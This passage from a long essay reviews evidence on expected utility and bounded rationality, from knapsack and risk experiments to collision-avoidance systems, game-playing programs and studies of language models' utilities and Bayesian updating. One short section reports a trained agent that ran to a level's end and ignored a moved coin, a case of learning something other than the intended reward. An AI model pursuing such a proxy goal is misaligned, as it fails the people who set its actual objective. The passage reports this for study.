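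The conclusion seems too strong. Participants could not leave to do something better with their time, and someone who can't tell whether a set is the best has some reason to keep looking. Researchers who knew the answer calculated the average gain of zero afterwards, and it may differ from the gain a participant could reasonably expect. The result does count against models in which people correctly estimate the gain from further thought.

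Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) looked for signs of such estimates in brain scans, as reported in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*. They asked 20 people whether any set of items could reach a target value within a weight limit. Participants had 25 seconds for each of 56 problems and answered 78 per cent correctly. Such problems are typically hardest when the target is near the level at which half of randomly generated problems have a solution. Participants could estimate a problem's difficulty early on by dividing the target by the total value of all the items, so the researchers expected harder problems to produce different brain activity from the start. They found no significant difference in the first five and a half seconds of solving, although differences appeared later. With only 20 people, the scans could have missed a weak early signal.

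In a January 2026 review of two decades of research, Bossaerts concludes that people do not appear to allocate effort in advance when they face a hard choice, though the effort they make does track the problem's computational difficulty. This makes it unlikely that people calculate what a minute of thought is worth before spending it, as the driver did with the map. The experiments don't rule out that people have learned good habits about when to give up.

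### An argument against Savage's axioms

Bossaerts and colleagues use the knapsack results to argue that Savage's framework is intractable and its axioms implausible. They mainly criticise the completeness axiom. They write that a shopper with ten goods to combine might need 102,247,563 comparisons to rank the bundles, but that number is the count of possible rankings of ten things, with ties allowed. Ten goods make 1,024 bundles, which a good sorting method can rank with about 9,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons becomes a serious problem with forty goods, which make more than a trillion bundles.

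Even then, the knapsack experiments do not show that people lack preferences between options. Anyone can compare two packed knapsacks by adding up their values, but people can't reliably find the best of all possible knapsacks. The experiments are better evidence against the as-if representation, which requires the agent to choose the best option from every menu.

Their argument works better against logical omniscience. They imagine ten securities, one for each item in the table. Each pays $1 if its item belongs to the best set and nothing otherwise. The table determines every payment, so a logically omniscient investor would know them all, but a real investor has to guess or compute them.

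Bossaerts and colleagues also claim that probabilities are a poor tool for this sort of uncertainty. They simulate an investor who fills the knapsack at random, notes which items appear in the best set so far, and adjusts the probabilities. After 30 tries, the probabilities were still moving erratically. Only 82 sets in the example leave no room for another item, so listing them all would be quicker. If each is equally likely to come up, random filling has a 31 per cent chance of finding the best in 30 tries and needs about 245 tries for a 95 per cent chance. (The paper gives 5 per cent and 400 tries, which do not follow from its own figure of 1 in 82.)

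The simulation shows that random search is wasteful, but Savage's axioms don't require random search. The simulated investor doesn't use Bayes' rule either, since its probabilities are running averages. An agent that treated each computation as an act with its own expected utility could choose to list the sets instead. But it would face the regress of deciding how to decide, which is a more serious difficulty than the one in the simulation.

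### Ignoring links between decisions

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiment on choice bracketing in 1981. They asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles directly, everybody chose the better one.

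That design can show that someone fails to consider the choices together, but not what they do instead. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, ran three experiments in which people divided budgets between investments, between other people, or between fictitious goods with known payoffs. Each decision had several parts, and payment depended only on their total. By repeating a part in different decisions, they could check whether a participant made the same choice in it regardless of the other parts.

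In each experiment, between 40 and 43 per cent of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing (treating each decision separately), allowing for small mistakes, and between 0 and 15 per cent made choices consistent with broad bracketing (considering all the decisions together). The others fitted neither pattern well. Ellis and Freeman also assigned each person to the model that best described their choices, penalising models that could fit almost anything. They classed 73 per cent as narrow bracketers, 14 per cent as broad bracketers and 5 per cent as in between.

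This looks like the behaviour Camara's Theorem 1 predicts for tractable agents who obey the axioms. But the theorem concerns long menus, and Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations and takes a minute to work out on paper, so intractability can't explain why people fail at it. They may follow a habit that saves effort elsewhere, or not notice that the choices are connected. Ellis and Freeman did not try to distinguish between such explanations.

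### Mistakes that look like attitudes to risk

Economists have usually treated people's odd choices between gambles as evidence about their tastes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, suggests that many of these choices are errors in evaluating complicated options. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 are empty. The lottery version pays the contents of one random box, while the "deterministic mirror" pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A person who dislikes risk can reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake that can lose them money.

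The 184 people in the main experiment valued the lotteries as earlier research would predict. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 as a more realistic description of choice than expected utility, attributes this pattern to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But the pattern was 97 per cent as strong for the mirrors, which involve no probabilities. Participants' apparent aversion to losses was about 80 per cent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). Among 113 students who played for five times the stakes, the figures for mirrors fell to 82 per cent for the valuation pattern and 54 per cent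 for loss aversion.

If Oprea is right, many departures from expected utility are mistakes that people would not defend. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found some support for this view in 2022, when they asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms, and when their later choices broke one, they often changed those choices, as Savage did after Allais tested him over lunch. This is evidence that people accept the axioms on reflection, but not that the axioms are correct or that people could follow them in larger problems.

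Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argue in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (2025) that Oprea's design confused people. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the 25 per cent who made none, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, but valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern. About 21 per cent of all participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of $25, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

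Confused answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory describes. Suppose 70 per cent of people correctly value the mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $2.50, and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The mean valuation is then $5.50, as if people overweighted a small probability. For a 90 per cent chance, the mean is $19.50 instead of $22.50, as if they underweighted a large one. The median valuation is correct in both cases.

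Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants, who improved as they went along. Even among participants who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors differed significantly from the correct ones. About three-quarters of all wrong valuations were in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. Oprea argues that the median hides these errors because it happens to fall among the people who answered correctly.

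This reply shows that the errors are lopsided, but random answers would be lopsided too. If the correct value is $2.50 on a scale from $0 to $25, nine in ten random answers are too high. People who are careless with lotteries would also tend to be careless with mirrors, which could produce the correlation. Two later studies raise further doubts. Wu offered people simple choices between two options and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that Oprea's method of eliciting values failed a basic consistency test for 55 per cent of subjects.

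Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can occur without risk but denies that this refutes prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the behaviour was rational, and they derived it from general features of perception, such as judging changes against a reference point. Complexity would then help explain the pattern without replacing the theory. The dispute matters less for expected utility than for prospect theory, because nobody should read a person's utility function directly from these valuations, whether they come from difficulty, confusion or perception.

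### Simple rules on real data

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested whether simple rules could match a standard statistical method. They collected 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices, the fertility of fish and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Each task was to judge which of two things had the higher value, using yes-or-no cues. For example, one task was to judge which of two schools had more dropouts, using cues such as whether attendance was above the median.

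*Take-the-best* looks at the cues one at a time, beginning with the one that has been right most often when it distinguished between two cases. It decides using only the first cue that differs between the two schools. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each school and gives them all equal weight. *Multiple regression* calculates the weights that best fit the data. The researchers fitted each method to half of each data set and tested it on the other half.

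| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data it was fitted to | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best but did worst on new data. In the Chicago data, for example, the regression had to estimate a weight for each of 18 cues, plus a constant, from about 28 of the 57 schools. With so few cases, many of the weights reflected chance patterns in the sample.

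The margins are small, and the comparison favoured the simple rules in some ways. Turning numerical cues into yes-or-no ones discards information that a regression could have used, and ordinary regression has no protection against small samples. The 20 data sets were also not randomly selected from the problems people face. The results therefore show that ignoring information can help in some realistic settings, but not how often it does.

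### Splitting money equally

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal ran a similar test on investments in 2009. Harry Markowitz had shown in 1952 how to find the portfolio with the best balance between expected return and risk, given the averages, variances and correlations of the assets' returns. Investors have to estimate these from past data. The simple alternative is to divide the money equally among all the assets, which requires no estimates.

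The researchers compared equal division with 14 optimising methods on seven data sets, mostly using the previous ten years of monthly returns to choose each portfolio. None of the methods did consistently better than equal division. The researchers measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of that excess. On a data set covering ten sectors of the American stock market and the market as a whole, equal division had a monthly ratio of 0.19. Markowitz's method would have reached 0.38 with hindsight, but achieved only 0.08 using past data.

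DeMiguel and his co-authors then calculated how much data the basic optimising method would need before it could be expected to outperform the simple rule. With figures typical of American shares, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. No stock market has records that long, and conditions would change well before they could be collected.

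Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the inputs were at fault. Five or ten years of returns can imply that shares will do worse than cash, which no sensible investor would assume. When they used longer records or simple, plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. This is a fair defence of optimisation by skilled users, but it depends on someone judging which inputs are plausible.

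### Why less information can be better

Any rule fitted to data can go wrong in two ways. It may be too simple to represent the truth, which statisticians call bias, or its answer may depend too much on the particular sample it was fitted to, which they call variance. The expected squared error of an estimate is the squared bias plus the variance. A simple rule is therefore more accurate than a more complex one when it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

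Suppose an investor must divide money between two funds with independent returns. Each has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year, and one fund earns 2 points more on average, though the investor doesn't know this. Her utility is the expected return minus 1.25 times the variance. If she knew which fund was better and by how much, she would put 60 per cent of her money in it, and her utility would be 0.1 points a year higher than with an equal split.

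An equal split assumes that the gap is zero, so its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, which gives an expected squared error of 4. Estimating the gap from *T* years of returns has no bias, but its variance is 800/*T*. With ten years of returns the variance is 80, so the estimate is typically off by about 9 points. An investor who treats that estimate as exact might put anything from 15 to 105 per cent of her money in the better fund, selling the other short if the share exceeds 100 per cent.

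| Years of data | Typical error in the estimated gap | Yearly gain or loss compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 points | −1.90 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | −0.30 points |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | +0.08 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | +0.10 points |

The optimiser in this example needs 200 years of data to break even, but the calculation takes seconds, so a faster computer would not help. Limits on computation and limits on evidence are therefore separate reasons to prefer a simple rule, and the studies of take-the-best and equal division mostly concern limits on evidence.

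### Heuristics as extreme priors

A defender of expected utility can reply that the investor who trusts her estimate isn't maximising expected utility. She acts as if she were certain of the gap, though ten years of data leave her very unsure. A Bayesian investor would combine the data with a prior. Suppose her prior is that gaps between such funds are around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the ten-year record shows a gap of 9 points, she multiplies it by 4/(4 + 80) and concludes that the likely gap is 0.43 points. She then puts 52 per cent in the apparently better fund, while the investor who trusts the raw estimate puts in 95 per cent. The Bayesian would divide her money equally if her prior allowed no gap.

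Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved a general result of this kind in 2018. They built families of Bayesian models with ordinary regression at one end, where the prior has no influence, and a heuristic at the other, where the prior is infinitely strong. For tallying, the prior gives each cue's weight the correct sign but holds it close to zero. As the prior grows stronger, the data matter less and the weights become equal, so only the number of cues on each side affects the choice. A different prior, which makes the model ignore correlations between cues, leads to take-the-best.

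They tested these models on the 20 data sets from 1999 and found that priors of intermediate strength did best. Giving some information less weight was better than either ignoring it or trusting it fully. Similarly, Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found in 2011 that investment portfolios mixing equal division with an optimised method beat equal division alone in most of their tests.

The reply restores expected utility as a standard for evaluating methods. It explains why the heuristics succeed and identifies methods that do better. But it gives less help with how to make a decision. Parpart and her co-authors deliberately set aside how much computation the methods need, and the right strength for the prior still has to be found. Several of the 14 methods in the 2009 study were Bayesian ones designed to allow for estimation error, and they did not consistently beat equal division either. A person who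 uses take-the-best gets most of the benefit of a good prior without having to state one.

### Choosing the right rule

Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who advocate simple heuristics, describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of rules, each of which works well in certain environments. An agent therefore has to match the rule to the environment. If the gap between the two funds were 10 points instead of 2, estimating it would beat an equal split after only 8 years. But the investor would have to know roughly how large the gap is to choose between the two rules.

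Setting up a single heuristic can also be hard. Take-the-best orders the cues by how often each has been right on its own, which is quick to calculate but does not always give the most accurate order. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the order with the fewest mistakes on known data is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no tractable method can even guarantee an order whose number of mistakes is within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

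Maria Otworowska, Iris van Rooij and co-authors extended this argument to the whole toolbox in 2018. In their model, the toolbox contains simple rules for acting and another simple rule for selecting among them. Using such a toolbox is fast, but finding one that gives a satisfactory action in enough situations is NP-hard. They point out that the difficulty remains even if evolution or learning is supposed to have found the toolbox, because those processes would also have had limited resources. Patricia Rich, van Rooij and others argued in 2021 that if nobody ought to do what they cannot do, and people are therefore excused from ideal calculation because it is intractable, they are also excused from finding a well-adapted toolbox, which is intractable too.

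Supporters of heuristics can answer that these are worst-case results, that real environments may have helpful structure, and that a toolbox can be useful without meeting any fixed threshold. These are good answers, and defenders of expected utility can give the same ones about approximate maximisation. So anyone who rejects optimisation because it is intractable in general needs another reason to accept heuristics. Tests on data can provide one for particular tasks. For example, equal division has done well in tests with diversified portfolios and a few decades of returns. Those results are little help to someone choosing between two jobs, and they can't show that simple rules are the rational way to decide in general.

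## Deployed machines that make decisions

Engineers can look inside a machine to see how it chooses, whereas psychologists have to infer how people choose. A machine's design, training or operation may involve probabilities, utilities and maximisation, and a machine may use them at one stage but not at another.

### Expected costs in a table

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Large airliners carry one called TCAS, which follows fixed rules. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed a successor, ACAS X, by minimising expected cost, which is the same as maximising expected utility with costs counted as negative utilities. This is probably the strongest practical case for the claim, because the designers wrote down the probabilities and utilities and a computer found the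 best choice for every situation in their model.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a Markov decision process. In the version for airliners, a state consists of the difference in height between the two aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the previous instruction, and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally. The model allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for variation in how quickly pilots respond. It assigns a large penalty to a near miss and a small one to each instruction to the pilots. The computer works backwards from the moment of the possible collision.

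In a toy version, height is divided into bands, and the aircraft starts level with the intruder or above it. Without an instruction, the aircraft stays in its band 50 per cent of the time, drifts up one band 25 per cent of the time, and drifts down one band 25 per cent of the time. If the system tells the pilot to climb, the aircraft rises one band 80 per cent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. Ending in the intruder's band carries a penalty of 1,000, and each instruction carries a penalty of 10.

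| Position | Last step: no instruction | Last step: climb | Step before: no instruction | Step before: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same band as the intruder | 500 | **210** | 110 | **60** |
| One band above | 250 | **10** | 57.5 | **12** |
| Two bands above | **0** | 10 | **2.5** | 10 |

The computer fills in the last step first. If the aircraft is one band above the intruder, doing nothing carries a one-in-four chance of a collision and an average penalty of 250, so giving an instruction has a much lower penalty. The computer then uses the lower figure in each row to calculate the step before. An aircraft two bands above the intruder has a one-in-four chance of drifting into a state with a penalty of 10, so waiting has an average penalty of 2.5 and the system stays silent.

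The real collision avoidance model can need as many as 10 million states. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. There are more possible sequences of events than particles in the universe, but the calculation works backwards, so it doesn't have to list them.

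In flight, the system only looks up costs in the table, once per second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it assigns probabilities to several possible states and averages their stored costs using those probabilities. Suppose the aircraft in the toy example has two steps left and is either one or two bands above the intruder. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is only one band above, waiting costs 8.0 on average and climbing costs 10.2. The system should tell the pilot to climb once that chance exceeds about 14 per cent.

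Planning with hidden information is PSPACE-hard in general. ACAS X avoids this difficulty by computing its table as if the exact state were always known and accounting for uncertainty only at the look-up. This amounts to assuming that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so the method can't account for the value of an action that would mainly improve the system's information. The approximation is good when new measurements arrive every second, but it doesn't exactly maximise expected utility, even within the model.

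### Where the costs came from

Nobody measured how bad an unnecessary alert is compared with a near miss. Katz and colleagues report that the designers spent 15 months repeatedly testing and adjusting the system. In the toy example, doubling the penalty for an instruction to 20 would raise the threshold for a climb instruction from 14 to 27 per cent. The designers can therefore adjust the penalty until the system behaves acceptably.

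The questioner on LessWrong worried about people who adjust utilities until the favoured option wins. Unlike those people, the engineers could check each version by measuring how often it allowed near misses and how often it disturbed pilots, and neither measurement used the costs in the table. They still had to decide how many extra alerts a given reduction in risk was worth, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations all had views on that.

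Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulations. Near misses were 4.8 per cent as likely with ACAS X as with no system, compared with 9.0 per cent for TCAS, and ACAS X issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. But when aircraft were landing side by side on parallel runways, ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS. The designers had not included such landings in the model, so this is a mild case of misspecification. They found the problem because they also tested the system on situations outside the model.

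EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a larger comparison, using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, was 16 to 24 per cent greater than TCAS's when pilots followed instructions, and about 47 per cent greater when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer instructions. TCAS was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. A design that maximises average utility can do worse in some kinds of encounter and still be an improvement overall.

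### Parts that the optimisation left out

When several intruders are close at once, ACAS X applies a maximin rule to expected utilities instead of maximising expected utility over all the intruders together. A table covering every combination of two intruders would be far larger than a table for one, so the system looks up each intruder separately. For each possible instruction, it takes the lowest expected utility across the intruders, then chooses the instruction with the highest such value. If two intruders are equally close on either side, turning left and turning right look equally bad, and the version that can order turns may recommend neither.

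Other limits come from fixed rules. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Wagner (2026) presented simulations of the accident to the US National Transportation Safety Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The airliner's TCAS warned of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction, because it gives none below 900 feet during a descent. Designers had set that limit by judgment to reduce nuisance alerts. ACAS Xa would have given the warning 8 seconds earlier, but its standard contains the same limit. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the simulated risk of a near miss fell by more than 90 per cent, so in this accident the limit mattered more than ACAS Xa's optimised table.

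ACAS X is also less widely deployed than its reputation suggests. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the standard in 2020 but has yet to certify a commercial product, according to The Air Current. FlightGlobal reports that European law has allowed airliners to carry ACAS X since March 2025, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) found no European deployments. A product manager at ACSS, which makes such equipment, did not expect ACAS Xa to appear until 2035 to 2040 unless Congress intervenes. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, writes that the system has flown on commercial aircraft for years, but seems to have confused approval with use. Line pilots did, however, fly with it during a nine-month evaluation across the United States.

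The approvals and tests show that expected cost minimisation is feasible to compute and good enough for this task. It is not the only method that works, because airliners have relied on a different one since the 1990s.

### Fixed margins and worst-case limits

TCAS assumes that both aircraft will continue at their present speed and direction. If they would pass too close too soon, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the weakest instruction in that direction that achieves a required margin. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the margin is 400 feet. Limiting the climb or levelling off would not achieve it, but descending at 1,500 feet a minute would, so TCAS orders that rather than a descent at 2,500.

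This is close to Simon's satisficing. The rule uses no probabilities and doesn't weigh extra separation against extra disturbance, although engineers used statistical models of air traffic to test it. Its designers wanted instructions that pilots could understand and carry out under stress. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that computing and storing a table like that of ACAS X was not feasible when TCAS was developed, so the designers also had little choice.

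Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and both pilots obey. Its weakness is that it considers only one predicted future. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's order to descend. TCAS had told the other crew to descend, which they did, and the aircraft collided. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its instructions, which would have prevented the collision. ACAS X assigns probabilities to different responses by pilots, which is consistent with its larger advantage over TCAS in the European tests when one pilot disobeys.

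Electricity grid operators use a worst-case rule every day. The "N−1" criterion requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or generator. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a city. The operator may send only 200 megawatts, so that two lines can carry the load if the third fails. Sending more for an hour might save £5,000 but cause a £20 million blackout if a line failed. If the chance of a failure is 3 in 10,000, the expected loss is £6,000, so an expected-value calculation and the N−1 rule both forbid it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is £2,000 and the calculation favours sending more, but the N−1 rule still forbids it.

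Operators use the rule because they can check it quickly with a computer and don't need an exact probability for every failure or a price for every blackout. They also optimise, since they usually choose the cheapest mix of power stations that the rule allows. A defender of expected utility could justify the rule as a good policy on average, but would need the probabilities that operators don't have to estimate when they follow it.

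Many other machines follow fixed rules at run time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives the example of an operator in Kubernetes, software that manages programs in data centres. The operator compares the system's actual state with the desired state and, if they differ, applies a known series of corrections. Its developers may have thought about costs, but the program does not need a utility function.

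### Programs that play games

Board games suit expected utility well because the rules define the outcomes and a win has a definite value. In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network estimates a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Training adjusts the value to predict the final results of games, so the value is an estimate of expected utility.

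To choose a move, AlphaZero also searches ahead. It repeatedly follows promising lines of play, favouring moves with a high average value but also moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. One simplified version gives each move the score

Q + P × √N / (1 + *n*),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P its probability from the network, *n* the number of times the search has tried it, and N the total number of tries. Suppose that after 100 tries, move A has an average value of 0.30, a probability of 0.6 and 80 tries, while B has 0.25, 0.3 and 20. A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.39, so the search looks at B next, although A seems better. At the end, in match play, AlphaZero makes the move it has tried most often, not necessarily the one with the highest average value.

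Unlike Russell and Wefald's rule, AlphaZero's search formula selects what to compute without estimating the value of each computation. Jean-Bastien Grill and co-authors showed in 2020 that the shares of tries given to each move approximate the solution of another maximisation problem. That problem resembles Ortega and Braun's free energy, with the network's move probabilities as the habits and a penalty for departing from them that shrinks as the search continues. AlphaZero therefore uses expected values in both training and play, but it does not simply calculate them and choose the move with the highest.

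AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so a good estimate of value can make up for a great deal of search.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, did not need the rules for its search. It learned a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves without reproducing the board, and it matched AlphaZero at all three games. Savage had no criteria for reducing a large world to a small one. MuZero learned such a reduction for each game using a clear reward and millions of rounds of practice, which a person choosing a career doesn't have.

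Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, winning about 14.7 big blinds (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. It prepared by playing against itself and minimising regret. For each decision, the basic method keeps a running total of how much more each action would have won than the program's actual play. If the totals are 30 for calling, 10 for raising and below zero for folding, the program next calls 75 per cent of the time and raises 25 per cent.

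In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this makes average play approach an equilibrium, a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, this strategy averages 0 a round against somebody who plays rock half the time and the others a quarter each, while always playing paper averages 0.25. But an opponent who notices the constant paper can switch to scissors and win every round. The equilibrium player scores less against predictable opponents but does not need a prior over opponents.

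Pluribus, by the same researchers, extended the method to six players in 2019 and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands against professionals. With six players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losses, so the main evidence for the method is that Pluribus won. Both programs still use probabilities for the cards and count winnings in chips, so they are an exception to expected utility maximisation only in how they treat opponents.

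Later chess programs mix these methods. Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network to score positions, inside a search that assumes the opponent will make the best reply. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and co-authors trained a network with 270 million parameters on Stockfish's evaluations. It plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Like ACAS X, it relies on the results of earlier computation, but its values are approximate and it can estimate them for positions that were not in its training data.

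### Training language models on reward

Language models are harder to classify because their developers don't specify how the models reach decisions. A model first learns to predict text. Developers often then fit a reward function to people's judgments of its answers, and train the model to increase its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, this objective is exactly the free energy formula, with the original model in place of the cook's habits.

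Even perfect training of this kind does not produce a reward maximiser. Suppose the original model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, and B's reward is 2 units higher. With α at 1, the optimal trained model gives B only 45 per cent of the time, so it still gives A, the answer with the lower reward, more often.

The trained model may also have learned something other than the reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Although it had been trained to maximise expected reward, it was not choosing actions by how likely they were to get the coin.

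A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text, and when it works as an agent, it also uses tools and revises its plans. Foster points out that such agents can plan a course of action without a designer supplying a model of the task's states and the effects of each action. ACAS X has such a model. A language model can write out probabilities and utilities if asked, and something similar may happen inside the network, but neither follows from how it was trained.

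### Do their choices fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors tested whether language models choose as if they had a utility function. They gave the models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and asked which they preferred, repeating each question with the options in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility and some random variation. If the gap between two average utilities equals one standard deviation of the random variation in that gap, the fitted model predicts that the language model will choose the outcome with the higher average utility 84 per cent of the time.

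The fit improved as models became more capable, and cyclic preferences fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and co-authors also asked about lotteries and found that, in more capable models, a lottery's utility was closer to the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. On questions with open-ended answers, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

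This evidence avoids the triviality objection, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and the choices could have failed to fit a utility function. But forced choices can't reveal gaps in preferences. A model that cannot rank two outcomes still has to pick one, and averaging its answers over both orders of presentation can make the gap look like indifference. The 60 per cent figure also means that the fitted utilities did not predict many of the choices.

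The most widely reported result was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed to value lives in some countries much more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reported that this apparent ranking weakened once the model could answer that it had no preference. The paper also found that small changes in question format could change models' answers considerably. Predicting a model's behaviour in real tasks therefore requires more than one set of fitted utilities.

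Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is only weakly informative about AI behaviour for a more general reason, which is that it restricts how preferences fit together but not what they are. They therefore recommend also studying a system's internal mechanisms and the economic pressures on it. They add that designers could build tools whose preferences are coherent within a task, without a single utility function across all tasks. They make a conceptual argument and don't measure how coherent current models are. If the trend in Mazeika's results has continued, newer models' preferences may fit a utility function better, but even a good fit would not show that the models calculate with one.

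### Do they update as Bayes' rule requires?

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta et al., 2025) tested how language models predict flips of biased coins. The models started with biases of their own, even when told how the coin was weighted. After seeing enough flips, they updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and their remaining errors came mainly from the poor starting point. People often use "Bayesian" to mean both having a sensible prior and updating it correctly, but in this task the models were better at the second.

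In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and co-authors tested language models on a task closer to an assistant's work. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which the user preferred. To recommend well, it had to work out gradually how much the user cared about price, duration and other features. After five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule to the user's choices was right about 81 per cent of the time. The language models did considerably worse and typically improved little after the first round.

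Training the models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including its early mistakes, raised their agreement with it to about 80 per cent. They learned more from this than from examples in which the assistant always gave the right answer. The skill also carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping. The researchers used Bayes' rule to produce the training examples, and the trained models had no separate step for applying it.

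Sohaib Imran and co-authors compared five families of models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). They checked whether a model's probabilities for competing claims changed in proportion to how strongly it thought each claim predicted the evidence. Larger and more capable models were more consistent. All three studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, so the error sizes they report are probably out of date. The tests also use few hypotheses, and good results on them are weak evidence of how models perform on problems where exact updating is intractable.

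### How much should an agent think?

An agent that estimated the value of computation well would do little on easy tasks and more where extra computation helped. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent asked to replace one icon on a web page with another already in the project. It could spend several minutes rereading files and checking the site's structure before changing two lines.

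The score for such waste is the excess cost of a run divided by the lowest cost that would have been enough, so a score of 4 means that the agent spent five times what was necessary. The proposed method, E3, estimates how much of a project a task involves, tries the smallest plausible edit, and looks at more files only if a check fails. On 121 simulated editing tasks, it succeeded every time and cost 85 per cent less than a cautious policy that first gathered as much information as possible. It cost 16 per cent less than a stronger policy that already adapted its search.

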